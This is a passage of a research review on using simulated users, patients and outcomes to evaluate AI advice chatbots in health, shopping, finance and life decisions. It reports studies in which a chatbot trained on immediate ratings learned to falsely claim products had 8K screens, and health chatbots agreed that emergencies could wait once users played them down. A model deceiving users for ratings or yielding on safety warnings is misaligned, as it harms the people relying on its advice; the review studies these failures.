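Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios. They asked participants what they would do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. *Nature Medicine* later published the study.

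When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. A developer who tested the chatbots only on these simulated patients would have expected nearly twice as many people to name a relevant condition as actually did. The simulations also failed to predict where people would go wrong.

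The transcripts suggest that people lost information both when they wrote to the chatbot and when they read its replies. In about half of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out some relevant facts. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, usually alongside wrong ones, but many people didn't include it in their final answer.

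*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) cites clinical research showing that real patients often describe their symptoms vaguely to doctors and omit important details unless asked. A simulated patient has all the facts in its prompt and tends to repeat them clearly.

Suppose someone with back pain also has numbness between the legs, which can be a sign of an emergency. Let q be the probability that the person mentions the numbness, a₁ the probability that the chatbot gives the right advice if they do, a₀ the probability that it does so if they don't, and c the probability that the person makes the right decision after getting the right advice. If people never make the right decision after wrong advice, the probability of a right decision is

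c × (q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀)

With q = 0.5, a₁ = 0.95, a₀ = 0.25 and c = 0.6, this is 36%. For a simulated patient who always mentions the numbness and always understands the reply, it is 95%.

Suppose a second chatbot asks everyone with back pain about numbness, which raises a₀ to 0.85. The share of real people who make the right decision rises from 36% to 54%, but the simulated share stays at 95%. The simulation therefore misses the benefit of asking the question, just as a simulation of a saver who never lapses misses the benefit of an automatic transfer.

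The participants in the Oxford trial weren't ill, so the trial shows what people decided in imagined cases, not what they would do about their own symptoms. This is a common limitation. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found that studies comparing people's responses to chatbots and doctors mostly measured intentions rather than actions. The trial's chatbots are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, but that wouldn't tell us whether newer simulated patients are more realistic.

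### Too cooperative and too typical

The most detailed comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators as they worked through the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same chatbot. The chatbot succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

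Simulated customers were easier for the chatbot to serve than real ones. They tended to give more details at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. When GPT-5.1 rated people's conversations with the chatbot, it also gave higher scores for willingness to use the chatbot again than those people did.

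The people in this study were also playing customers, and their instructions specified what they wanted. Someone whose own holiday is at stake might be less patient, which would make the real gap larger.

The size of the error also depends on which model plays the user and which people it simulates. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the success rate of a GPT-4o shopping assistant ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer. When real people used the assistant, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulation that ignores dialect gives one success rate for both groups, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

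Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were for people. Some of this gap is probably due to chance. They classed a task as hardest if the assistant failed it in all five simulated runs, but a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Such tasks would look easier if the same simulated users tried them again. The difference between dialects isn't affected by this, because both groups drew their tasks from the same set.

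Simulated patients are also too typical. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and other conditions. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. A real patient might sleep badly but eat normally, while a simulated one tends to report at least a little of every symptom. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the items, while simulated patients did so for 0–4.5%.

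People who are faking underuse the answer "not at all" less than models do. In one of the datasets, researchers had told uninjured students to feign an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same scores. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37.

This limits what simulated patients can test. If a simulated patient has nearly every symptom, an interviewer that assumes a symptom is present without evidence will usually be right. Giving the simulator a real person's list of symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Anyone who has such records can use this method to make a simulated patient's condition more realistic, but it doesn't show how the patient will respond to advice.

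### Training simulators to sound like people

Prompting a simulator to be more realistic doesn't reliably work. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They also tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people. The chatbot succeeded less often with these models than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed the task instructions poorly. For example, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

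A newer training method aims to make simulated replies impossible to tell from real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a judge model a user's earlier messages, the user's real next reply and a simulated one. The judge gave a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the simulated reply was much more likely to be the real one. The simulator received the reward

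r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

and learned to write replies that earned more. The reward stops rising at a score of 5 because, in early tests, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones.

The researchers then asked people to pick the real reply. They picked the simulated one 57% of the time in conversations with chatbots and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, so the trained simulator was at least as convincing as the real users. The simulator has only 8 billion parameters, but a judge model scored it higher than much larger models without this training, including GPT-5, because the larger models tended to write long, cautious replies that sounded like a chatbot's.

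A simulator can sound like a person without making the decisions people make. If three in ten people make an excuse when a chatbot suggests seeing a doctor, a simulator that always agrees could still write only believable replies. Wang and colleagues aimed to produce something the user could have said, and a judge who sees one reply at a time may be unable to notice that the excuses are missing.

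Common ways of scoring simulators can miss this kind of fault or even reward it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, for example by telling them to accept broken work or to favour one chatbot. Scoring methods from four earlier studies each caught at most six of the ten faults, and none caught the favouritism. Some overall scores were higher for the users who accepted broken work. The researchers' scoring method caught all ten, but they designed it after seeing these gaps, so it needs testing on faults that other people choose. If developers trained an adviser on the reactions of simulated users who accept anything, the training would do little to improve its advice.

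### A game about trusting an expert

When the rules and payoffs are clear, simulated people have done better at predicting whether someone will accept a recommendation. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a travel expert recommends hotels. In each round, the expert sees seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and shows the player the text of one, and the player decides whether to go. A hotel is good if its average score is at least 8, and about half of them are. The player earns a point for going to a good hotel or staying away from a bad one, while the expert earns a point whenever the player goes.

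The human data came from 210 people who each played against six automated experts with different strategies. A greedy expert always shows the best review. An honest one shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. A game lasts ten rounds, and players find out after each round whether they chose well.

Researchers had language models play thousands of games with one-line personas, such as an instruction to behave like an optimistic person. They then trained a small neural network on the simulated players' decisions and used it to predict real people's decisions. When trained on about 4,100 players simulated by Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B, the network predicted 79.1% of human decisions correctly, roughly 1.5 percentage points better than when it was trained on 110 real players.

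A tougher comparison is with imaginary players who go whenever the review sounds good enough and ignore everything that happened before. Training on these players gave an accuracy of 76.6%, so the simulated players' behaviour added about 2.5 points. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Training on players simulated by Llama 3 8B gave an accuracy of only 71.9%, which is worse than training on the imaginary players who judge only the tone of each review.

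Past rounds matter because they show how far to trust the expert. Suppose a player thinks the expert is honest with probability h and otherwise greedy, and that the best review of any hotel is glowing. After a glowing review, the probability that the hotel is good is

0.5 / (1 − 0.5h)

If h is 0.8, the probability that the hotel is good is 83%, so the player should go. If the expert has already sent a glowing review of a bad hotel, h drops to 0 and the probability to 50%, so the same review is useless. Shapira and colleagues found that models produced better training data when their choices depended on past rounds in a more human way. Limiting a model's memory to the last one or two rounds made its data less useful.

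The predictions' one clear weakness was calibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives a 70% chance that a player will go, players go about 70% of the time. Networks trained only on simulated players were less well calibrated than those trained on people, so they would be less reliable for estimating how many people will follow a recommendation. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the 110 real players before having it simulate new ones raised accuracy to 80.1%. Also adding the real players' decisions to the network's training data cut the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08.

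This is good evidence that simulated people can help predict whether real people will take advice, and the test used decisions that real people made for points. But the game avoids most of the problems in the Oxford trial. Players have no symptoms to describe, so they can't leave any out, and the expert's message is a short review. Players also learn within seconds whether the advice was good, while someone who takes career advice may wait years to find out. The network was trained and tested on the same six experts, so the accuracy figures don't show how well it would predict responses to a new kind of adviser.

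### Looking for harm

AI evaluators mostly use simulated users to find out what a chatbot will say under pressure. ImpactBench ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, covering 809 good or bad behaviours. The models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviours and avoided the bad behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for bad ones. In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a stable job and an offer in another city. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare them, but when the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer."

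Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' own experts rated the simulated user as somewhat or very realistic in 70 of 86 conversations. On a sample of conversations, the judge model agreed with the majority of outside experts 83.3% of the time. However, Claude Sonnet 5, which played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the judge, were also among the ten models tested, and this could have affected their scores.

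Nobody checked what real people would do after such a conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes". They also warn that the failure rates don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, since the simulated users were trying to cause them. The share of users whom a chatbot harms in a given way is roughly

P(the user pushes this way) × P(bad reply) × P(the user acts on it) × P(acting causes harm)

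where each probability is conditional on the previous steps. ImpactBench estimates only the second. If one user in 100 pushed this hard, the chatbot gave a bad reply 47% of the time and 60% of those users acted on it, about 3 in 1,000 users would act on a bad reply. If one in ten pushed this hard, it would be about 28 in 1,000.

Simulated users can find dangerous replies without predicting how common they are. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots deployed by organisations in India, South Africa and Kenya. Several of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method, or for organisations involved with the chatbots. The chatbots often recognised an emergency at first but withdrew the warning when the user played it down without giving any new facts. One agreed with a pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was not a problem.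 Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning.

The researchers had to write this resistance into the scenarios because simulated users are too cooperative by default. Local experts compared the personas with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they judged the personas representative. Most simulators are checked less well, but this check doesn't show how many real patients play down an emergency or how many would stay at home after the chatbot agreed with them. The developers could start fixing the chatbots without those numbers.

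Claims about what happens to the user need stronger evidence. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,166 people who often posted in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. GPT-5-nano received five of each person's posts and imitated that person in 34-turn conversations with one of three chatbots. A classifier scored how much each message resembled posts from those communities. The scores rose over the conversation for these simulated users, but stayed level or fell for simulations of people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

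The researchers used a measure of word use to compare the simulated users' messages with real posts. The messages correlated at 0.75–0.80 with posts by the person they imitated, and at 0.61–0.70 with posts by someone else in a similar group. But the researchers had no real chatbot conversations by the same people, so they couldn't test whether those people's language would have changed in the same way as the simulated users' did. A model that has read five posts about paranoia may keep developing the theme for 34 turns because that is how it continues a text, while a real person might get bored, argue or stop to sleep.

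Adjusting the chatbot's replies to the user's current score made the increase much smaller, so what the chatbot says affects the simulated user. The researchers make no clinical claims and describe their results as changes in language within simulated conversations. To learn whether the adjusted replies would help real people, someone would have to follow real users over time and measure their beliefs and health as well as their wording.

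## From action to consequence: money, well-being and life outcomes

Once someone has acted on advice, the result depends on things outside their control, such as share prices, employers and how a sore back heals. The two main ways to simulate that result are to ask a language model to narrate it, or to feed the person's action into an explicit model of the world, such as equations for wages and investment returns. Narration can cover any kind of advice, but it is based on what people write about outcomes. Explicit models are easier to check, but they exist for only a few subjects, such as money. Individual lives remain hard to predict with either method, even when researchers know thousands of facts about each person.

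### Rewarding an adviser for simulated outcomes

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using ratings that people, or models standing in for them, give right after a conversation. A chatbot trained this way can earn a high rating by making a bad purchase sound good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome before asking for the rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

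In their main test, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products and decides which to buy, if any. A language model then simulates how the purchase turns out, for example whether the television has the 8K screen the customer needed. A simulated customer given the outcome compares two such conversations and picks the better one. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

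To see why the delay helps, let m be the chatbot's message, a the customer's action and P(a | m) the probability of that action after the message. If the customer gives a rating straight away, the chatbot's expected reward is roughly

Σₐ P(a | m) × B(a, m)

where B(a, m) is how well the customer expects action a to turn out after reading m. With hindsight, it is

Σₐ P(a | m) × W(a)

where W(a) is how well the action turns out in the simulated world. The chatbot can raise B by exaggerating. It can't raise W that way, provided the model that simulates the world doesn't see the conversation.

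When simulated customers rated the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but their purchases got worse. The chatbot learned, for instance, to claim that products had 8K screens when none did. When customers rated it with hindsight, both their satisfaction and the quality of their purchases rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying one that did scored up to 1, depending on the price.

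| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that simulated outcomes can improve the advice real people get, at least when the outcomes are easy to simulate. These outcomes were very easy to simulate, because a table of product features showed whether a purchase met the requirement.

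When outcomes are harder to simulate, errors in the simulated outcome become errors in the reward. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort these errors because they don't depend on what it tells the user. That is true of the chatbot's wording, but the chatbot also influences which action the person takes. Suppose that exercises improve back pain by 1 point and a new mattress improves it by 0.4 points. The simulation is right about exercises but gives the mattress 1.2 points because people write enthusiastic reviews of mattresses. If 60% of people follow either recommendation, the average reward is 0.6 for recommending exercises and 0.72 for recommending mattresses. Training would therefore push the chatbot towards mattresses, even though recommending them produces a real average improvement of only 0.24 points. A chatbot trained on many simulated outcomes would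 tend to find whichever actions the simulation overrates most.

The researchers acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages over a long time. Most of the advice people want about health, careers and relationships has outcomes of this kind.

### Guessing how satisfied people are

To describe how personal advice would turn out, a model has to predict what makes people's lives better or worse. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. (The published version is titled *Simulating human well-being with large language models*.) They gave four models a description of each person, including income, health, job, education and country, and asked them to estimate the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

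The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 to 1.80 for Gemma 3, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had the advantage of learning from 80% of the survey's real answers, while the models had no such data. Still, the difference between the best and worst of these methods is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

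Errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. Any forecast that stays near the middle of the scale has this problem to some extent, but it was worse for the language models than for the regression. The least satisfied people are probably also among those whom bad advice could harm most.

If a model makes the same error about someone with and without some advice, the error cancels out when we subtract one prediction from the other. Errors about how much satisfaction changes with a person's circumstances don't cancel, and the models made several of these. They underestimated how much more satisfied people are when they have a higher income or feel free to run their own lives. They exaggerated the penalties for unemployment and poor health, and three of the four models predicted a strong benefit from education, which had little association with satisfaction once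 income and other circumstances were held fixed. A simulator with these faults could overstate the benefit of going back to college and understate the benefit of a pay rise. (Education can still help by raising income, and none of these associations necessarily shows what would happen if someone's circumstances changed.)

The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted differences of at most half a point in either direction, even though they were given each person's country. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which contribute less training text.

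In a further experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models fake research papers linking invented habits to life satisfaction. In one pair, listening to unicorn voices was linked to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. Three of the models then predicted intermediate satisfaction for habits that the papers didn't mention but whose wording fell between the two, such as sensing the secrets of legendary beings. This suggests that the models' predictions about how an unfamiliar habit affects people depend partly on how similar its wording is to descriptions they have already processed.

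Giving a model the facts only partly corrects such errors. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average satisfaction is lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for those countries improved, but its predictions for Latin America also changed. All four models are now old. Newer ones may have more information about these countries, but they are still trained mostly on what people write.

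In the UK trial, people who received personal advice ended up with about the same well-being as people who had chatted about a hobby. A model that narrates how someone feels after taking sensible advice would probably predict an improvement, because stories about good advice usually end with one.

### Computing a lifetime of financial advice

Economists have long records of wages, job losses and investment returns, so they can calculate the consequences of financial decisions without using a language model to predict them. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89.

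One of these simulated people is 22, earns $29,480 and has no savings. The researchers draw a prompt written by someone in similar circumstances, a 23-year-old earning about $30,000, and replace the age and income with those of the simulated person. GPT-5.2 suggests, among other things, saving 15–30% of income. A second language model converts the advice into amounts, using the middle of the range. The person saves $6,633, with $1,000 in bonds and the rest in a diversified share fund. The economic model then randomly draws the next year's pay and investment returns. The person's income rises to $36,528, the shares are worth $6,247, and the process starts again with a new prompt. The language models give the advice and convert it into amounts, but they don't affect investment returns.

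Following the advice would bring most people closer to what economic theory recommends. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, while more than 99% of the simulated people invested in them at some point. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, but virtually all the simulated people built up a sizeable reserve by age 30 and had more than $1 million by retirement.

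The advice also had faults. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings, and retired people spent too little. Both faults became smaller when the researchers replaced people's prompts with their own detailed prompt, which set out the person's finances and asked for professional advice. A test that uses expert prompts would therefore overstate the quality of the advice ordinary people get, as in the Oxford medical trial. The results with Gemini 3 Flash were similar.

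To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using only the prompts that each group had written.

| Prompts written by | Compared with prompts by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower | Fewer risky assets |
| People with low financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | 4.1% lower | Fewer risky assets |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower | Less saving |

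Both groups in each comparison had the same luck with pay, jobs and investments, so the differences come entirely from the prompts and the advice. Researchers can therefore use an explicit model to compare what would happen to the same person under two pieces of advice, which they can't observe in any trial, but the comparison is only as accurate as the model.

The researchers also added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that didn't mention gender. GPT-5.2 recommended a share of risky assets that was 0.92 percentage points lower for prompts women had written, and another 0.54 points lower for prompts with the female label. About two thirds of this gap therefore came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one third from GPT-5.2 responding differently to the same question depending on the label.

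Lower average wealth doesn't mean the advice was worse. Shares earn more on average but can lose value just before someone retires, and some people would reasonably accept less wealth for less risk. The simulated people also can't borrow, so the model leaves out any benefit of paying off debt, which women's prompts mentioned more often than men's.

The most important assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, is that everyone follows the advice every year. The study therefore compares real survey respondents with simulated people who always do as advised. Suppose people invest the same amount every year for 43 years at a return of 5%. If 10% of those still saving stop each year and leave their money invested, average final wealth is only 38% of what it would be if everyone continued. If 8% stop each year instead, average final wealth is about 15% higher than it is at 10%. Small differences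 in how many people keep saving could therefore matter more than the differences in advice that the study found.

### How much is predictable at all

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict people's lives (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the real outcomes for half of the families.

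The organisers scored the predictions for other families by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the real outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome in the training data. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is about 11% smaller than when predicting the average for everyone (√0.8 = 0.89). At 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

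Complex methods predicted only slightly better than a regression with four variables, and the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were small for most families but large for the minority who experienced the event. The methods mostly failed to predict these less common outcomes, as simulations of people also do.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, checked whether the six outcomes had been unusually hard to predict. They used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each one. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen method did no better than predicting the average, and the median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01.

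Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Many of these change slowly or in a regular way, so earlier measurements predict them well. Such measurements are less useful for predicting the effects of advice, which usually aims to change something. Scales that combine several questions were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes (median 0.06 compared with 0.02), so simulators should probably be used to predict overall well-being before specific outcomes such as whether someone sleeps badly.

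More data can fix only part of the problem. If X is everything the researchers know about a person, the expected squared error of a prediction is

Var(Y | X) + E[(E[Y | X] − Ŷ)²]

The first term is the variation among people who look identical in the data. Only new information about each person can reduce it, and some of it is chance, which no information available in advance would remove. The second term is the distance from the best possible prediction, which shrinks with more training data and better methods. After interviewing 40 of the families, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

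*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the error comes from chance for one outcome, having a child. In a competition, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 0.76 with survey data from about 1,000 people and 0.59 with government records on 4 million. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to reach, but predictions from the records were still no better than those from the survey after adjustment for this difference.

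Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score by simulating a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and biological chance determined who had a child. A model given age, partnership and intentions would score only 0.86–0.94 on the survey sample, because couples with the same plans conceive at different times and some pregnancies fail. The best real score was well below this range, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of the error.

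People's stated intentions alone gave a score of 0.64, which most of the competing models failed to beat. When the researchers removed intentions from two of the best models, their performance dropped sharply. Asking a real person what they plan to do may therefore be more useful for prediction than knowing hundreds of other facts about them. A simulated person's stated intention is useful in this way only if it matches the real person's.

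### Language models trained on life histories

One team in the Dutch competition fine-tuned a language model on life histories written out as text. The model scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a standard method that combines many decision trees. Language models might do better than older methods because they are trained on so much text about how lives unfold, but this result doesn't show such an advantage.

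The most favourable result comes from *LifeSentence*, in which Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned the records of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey into lists of events, such as starting a job, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the lists for 80% of these people and had it predict the next event in the lives of the rest. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best of the other methods.

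Most of this gain was in timing. When judged only on the kind of event, the model was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best alternative. Some events were also easy to predict, because military service that starts must end, and the researchers assumed retirement at 67 for anyone without an earlier record of it. The task also assumes that another event will occur, while the Fragile Families teams had to predict whether an event would occur. The model may be a real advance, but its score doesn't show that lives are more predictable than the earlier studies suggested.

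Errors also build up as the model predicts further ahead. If it had an independent 35.3% chance of getting each event and age right, it would get the next three all right only about 4% of the time. It produces a single life story without a reliable estimate of how likely that story is, so it can't yet be used to estimate the chance that a decision will turn out badly.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures how many real people's data a standard machine-learning method needs to predict as accurately as a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned. On a large American household survey, the method needed data from about 600 people to match the language model on home ownership, but only about 20 to match it on hourly wages. For predicting someone's pay, then, interviewing a few dozen people would be more useful than relying on a language model's general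 knowledge.

None of these results directly measures how well a model can predict the effect of advice. In the formula at the start, bᵢ, the outcome without acting on the advice, cancels out, so a simulator could predict the effect well even if it could not predict how someone's life will go. Average effects can also be estimated precisely even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. If well-being has a standard deviation of 2 points and 5,000 people receive each piece of advice, the difference in average well-being between two pieces of advice has a standard error of only 0.04 points. But to predict whom the advice will harm, a simulator has to predict how the effect varies from person to person, and that may depend on the same unrecorded circumstances that make lives hard to predict.

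The German model shows why a good forecast isn't enough to predict the consequences of following advice. It correctly predicts that women's incomes fall after the birth of a child, but it learned this from observed incomes, not from an experiment. Someone could add a training course to a person's history and see how the predicted income changes. But if ambitious people are more likely to take courses, some of that change would reflect their ambition rather than the effect of the course.

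### How errors multiply along the chain

Forecasting what happens after someone receives advice requires several predictions, and moderate errors in them can add up to a large one. Suppose a chatbot can recommend either a demanding set of back exercises or a short daily walk. The numbers in this example are invented, and each share is of the people who completed the previous step.

| | Exercises, real | Exercises, simulated | Walk, real | Walk, simulated |
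| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the advice | 80% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Decide to follow it | 60% | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| Keep it up | 40% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Improvement for those who do | 2.0 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 point | 1.1 points |
| Average improvement for everyone | 0.38 points | 0.90 points | 0.50 points | 0.75 points |

The last row is the product of the four above it. No simulated figure in those four rows is more than 38% too high, but the predicted benefit of the exercises is 2.3 times the real one. For the walk, the predicted benefit is 1.5 times the real one, because most people already manage each step and there is less room to overestimate them. As a result, the simulation ranks the exercises above the walk, although the walk would help more. Simulations that make people too capable and too persistent will tend to favour demanding advice in this way.

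The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If four predictions are multiplied together and each is 25% too high, the result is about 1.25⁴ = 2.4 times the true value. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, independently of the others, some errors cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Simulated people often err in the same direction at several steps, by describing their problems too clearly, agreeing too readily and never giving up, so developers can't count on the errors cancelling.

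Predictions about individuals get worse in the same way. Suppose a digital twin has an 80% chance of matching the person it simulates at each of the first three steps, independently. Of the people who understand the advice, decide to follow it and keep it up, only 51% (0.8³) would have a twin that does all three.

Real data on some steps can correct the choice between the two recommendations even if the rest of the simulation stays wrong. Combining the real shares for the first three steps with the simulated improvements gives a predicted benefit of 0.44 points for the exercises and 0.55 for the walk. Both figures are still slightly too high, but the walk is now correctly predicted to help more.

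## Simulated societies: when many people act on the same advice

Chatbots give similar advice to many people at once, and those people share roads, job markets and friends. How much one person gains from following advice can therefore depend on how many others follow it. Researchers can try to model this with an agent society, in which many simulated people interact in a shared environment. They have checked these societies against very little human data. In the most detailed comparison so far, the simulation roughly matched the group's behavior but got individuals' behavior wrong.

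### The side road

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work on a main road, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 40 cars. A side road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars, and nobody uses it. Everyone's journey takes 35 minutes. If a chatbot tells one driver to take the side road, that driver saves about 20 minutes. The saving disappears as more people follow the same advice:

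| Drivers who follow the advice | Time on side road | Time on main road | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 300 | 30 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 600 | 45 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 1,000 | 65 minutes | (empty) | 65 minutes |

A trial that gave the advice to 20 drivers would find that it saved each of them almost 20 minutes, but would not show the jam that forms when many more drivers follow it. In earlier examples, overestimating uptake made advice look too good, but here it can make good advice look worthless. This would happen if a simulator predicted that 600 drivers would follow the advice when only 300 would.

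The formula at the start of the report no longer works either. It requires bᵢ, the outcome for someone who doesn't act, to be the same whatever advice people receive. Here, the effect on each person depends on what everyone else does. Drivers who ignore the advice get to work faster because others have left the main road.

Some advice can't help everyone, however well people follow it. If 20 equally qualified people have applied for a job, one more applicant has a 1 in 21 chance of getting it. If 1,000 more people apply on a chatbot's advice, each applicant's chance is only about 1 in 1,020, because the employer still hires one person.

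### How an agent society works

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), led by Joon Sung Park, who later led the interview study. It put 25 simulated people in a small virtual town and ran them on ChatGPT for two simulated days. Each started with a paragraph about their job, habits and relationships.

At each step, the program tells the agents what is happening near them and adds it to their memories. A memory is a dated sentence, such as one recording that the refrigerator is empty. The full list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program gives each memory a score and includes only the highest-scoring ones:

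score = recency + importance + relevance

The model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10. Relevance measures how similar the memory's meaning is to the current situation, and recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the agent last recalled the memory. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds them. Advice that an agent has not recalled for a week has a recency of 0.995¹⁶⁸, or 0.43, before rescaling. Whether an agent remembers advice therefore depends partly on this rate of decay, which the programmers chose without using data on how people forget.

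The model uses these memories to plan the agent's day and to change the plan when something happens. Two or three times a day, it draws broader conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student is devoted to his research. Agents who meet can talk, and the conversation goes into both their memories. The program then updates the environment, moving agents around the map or switching a coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee", and the next step begins.

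One agent started with the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they were too busy, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. This looks like the way people often fail to act on their intentions, but nobody compared the turnout with that in a real town.

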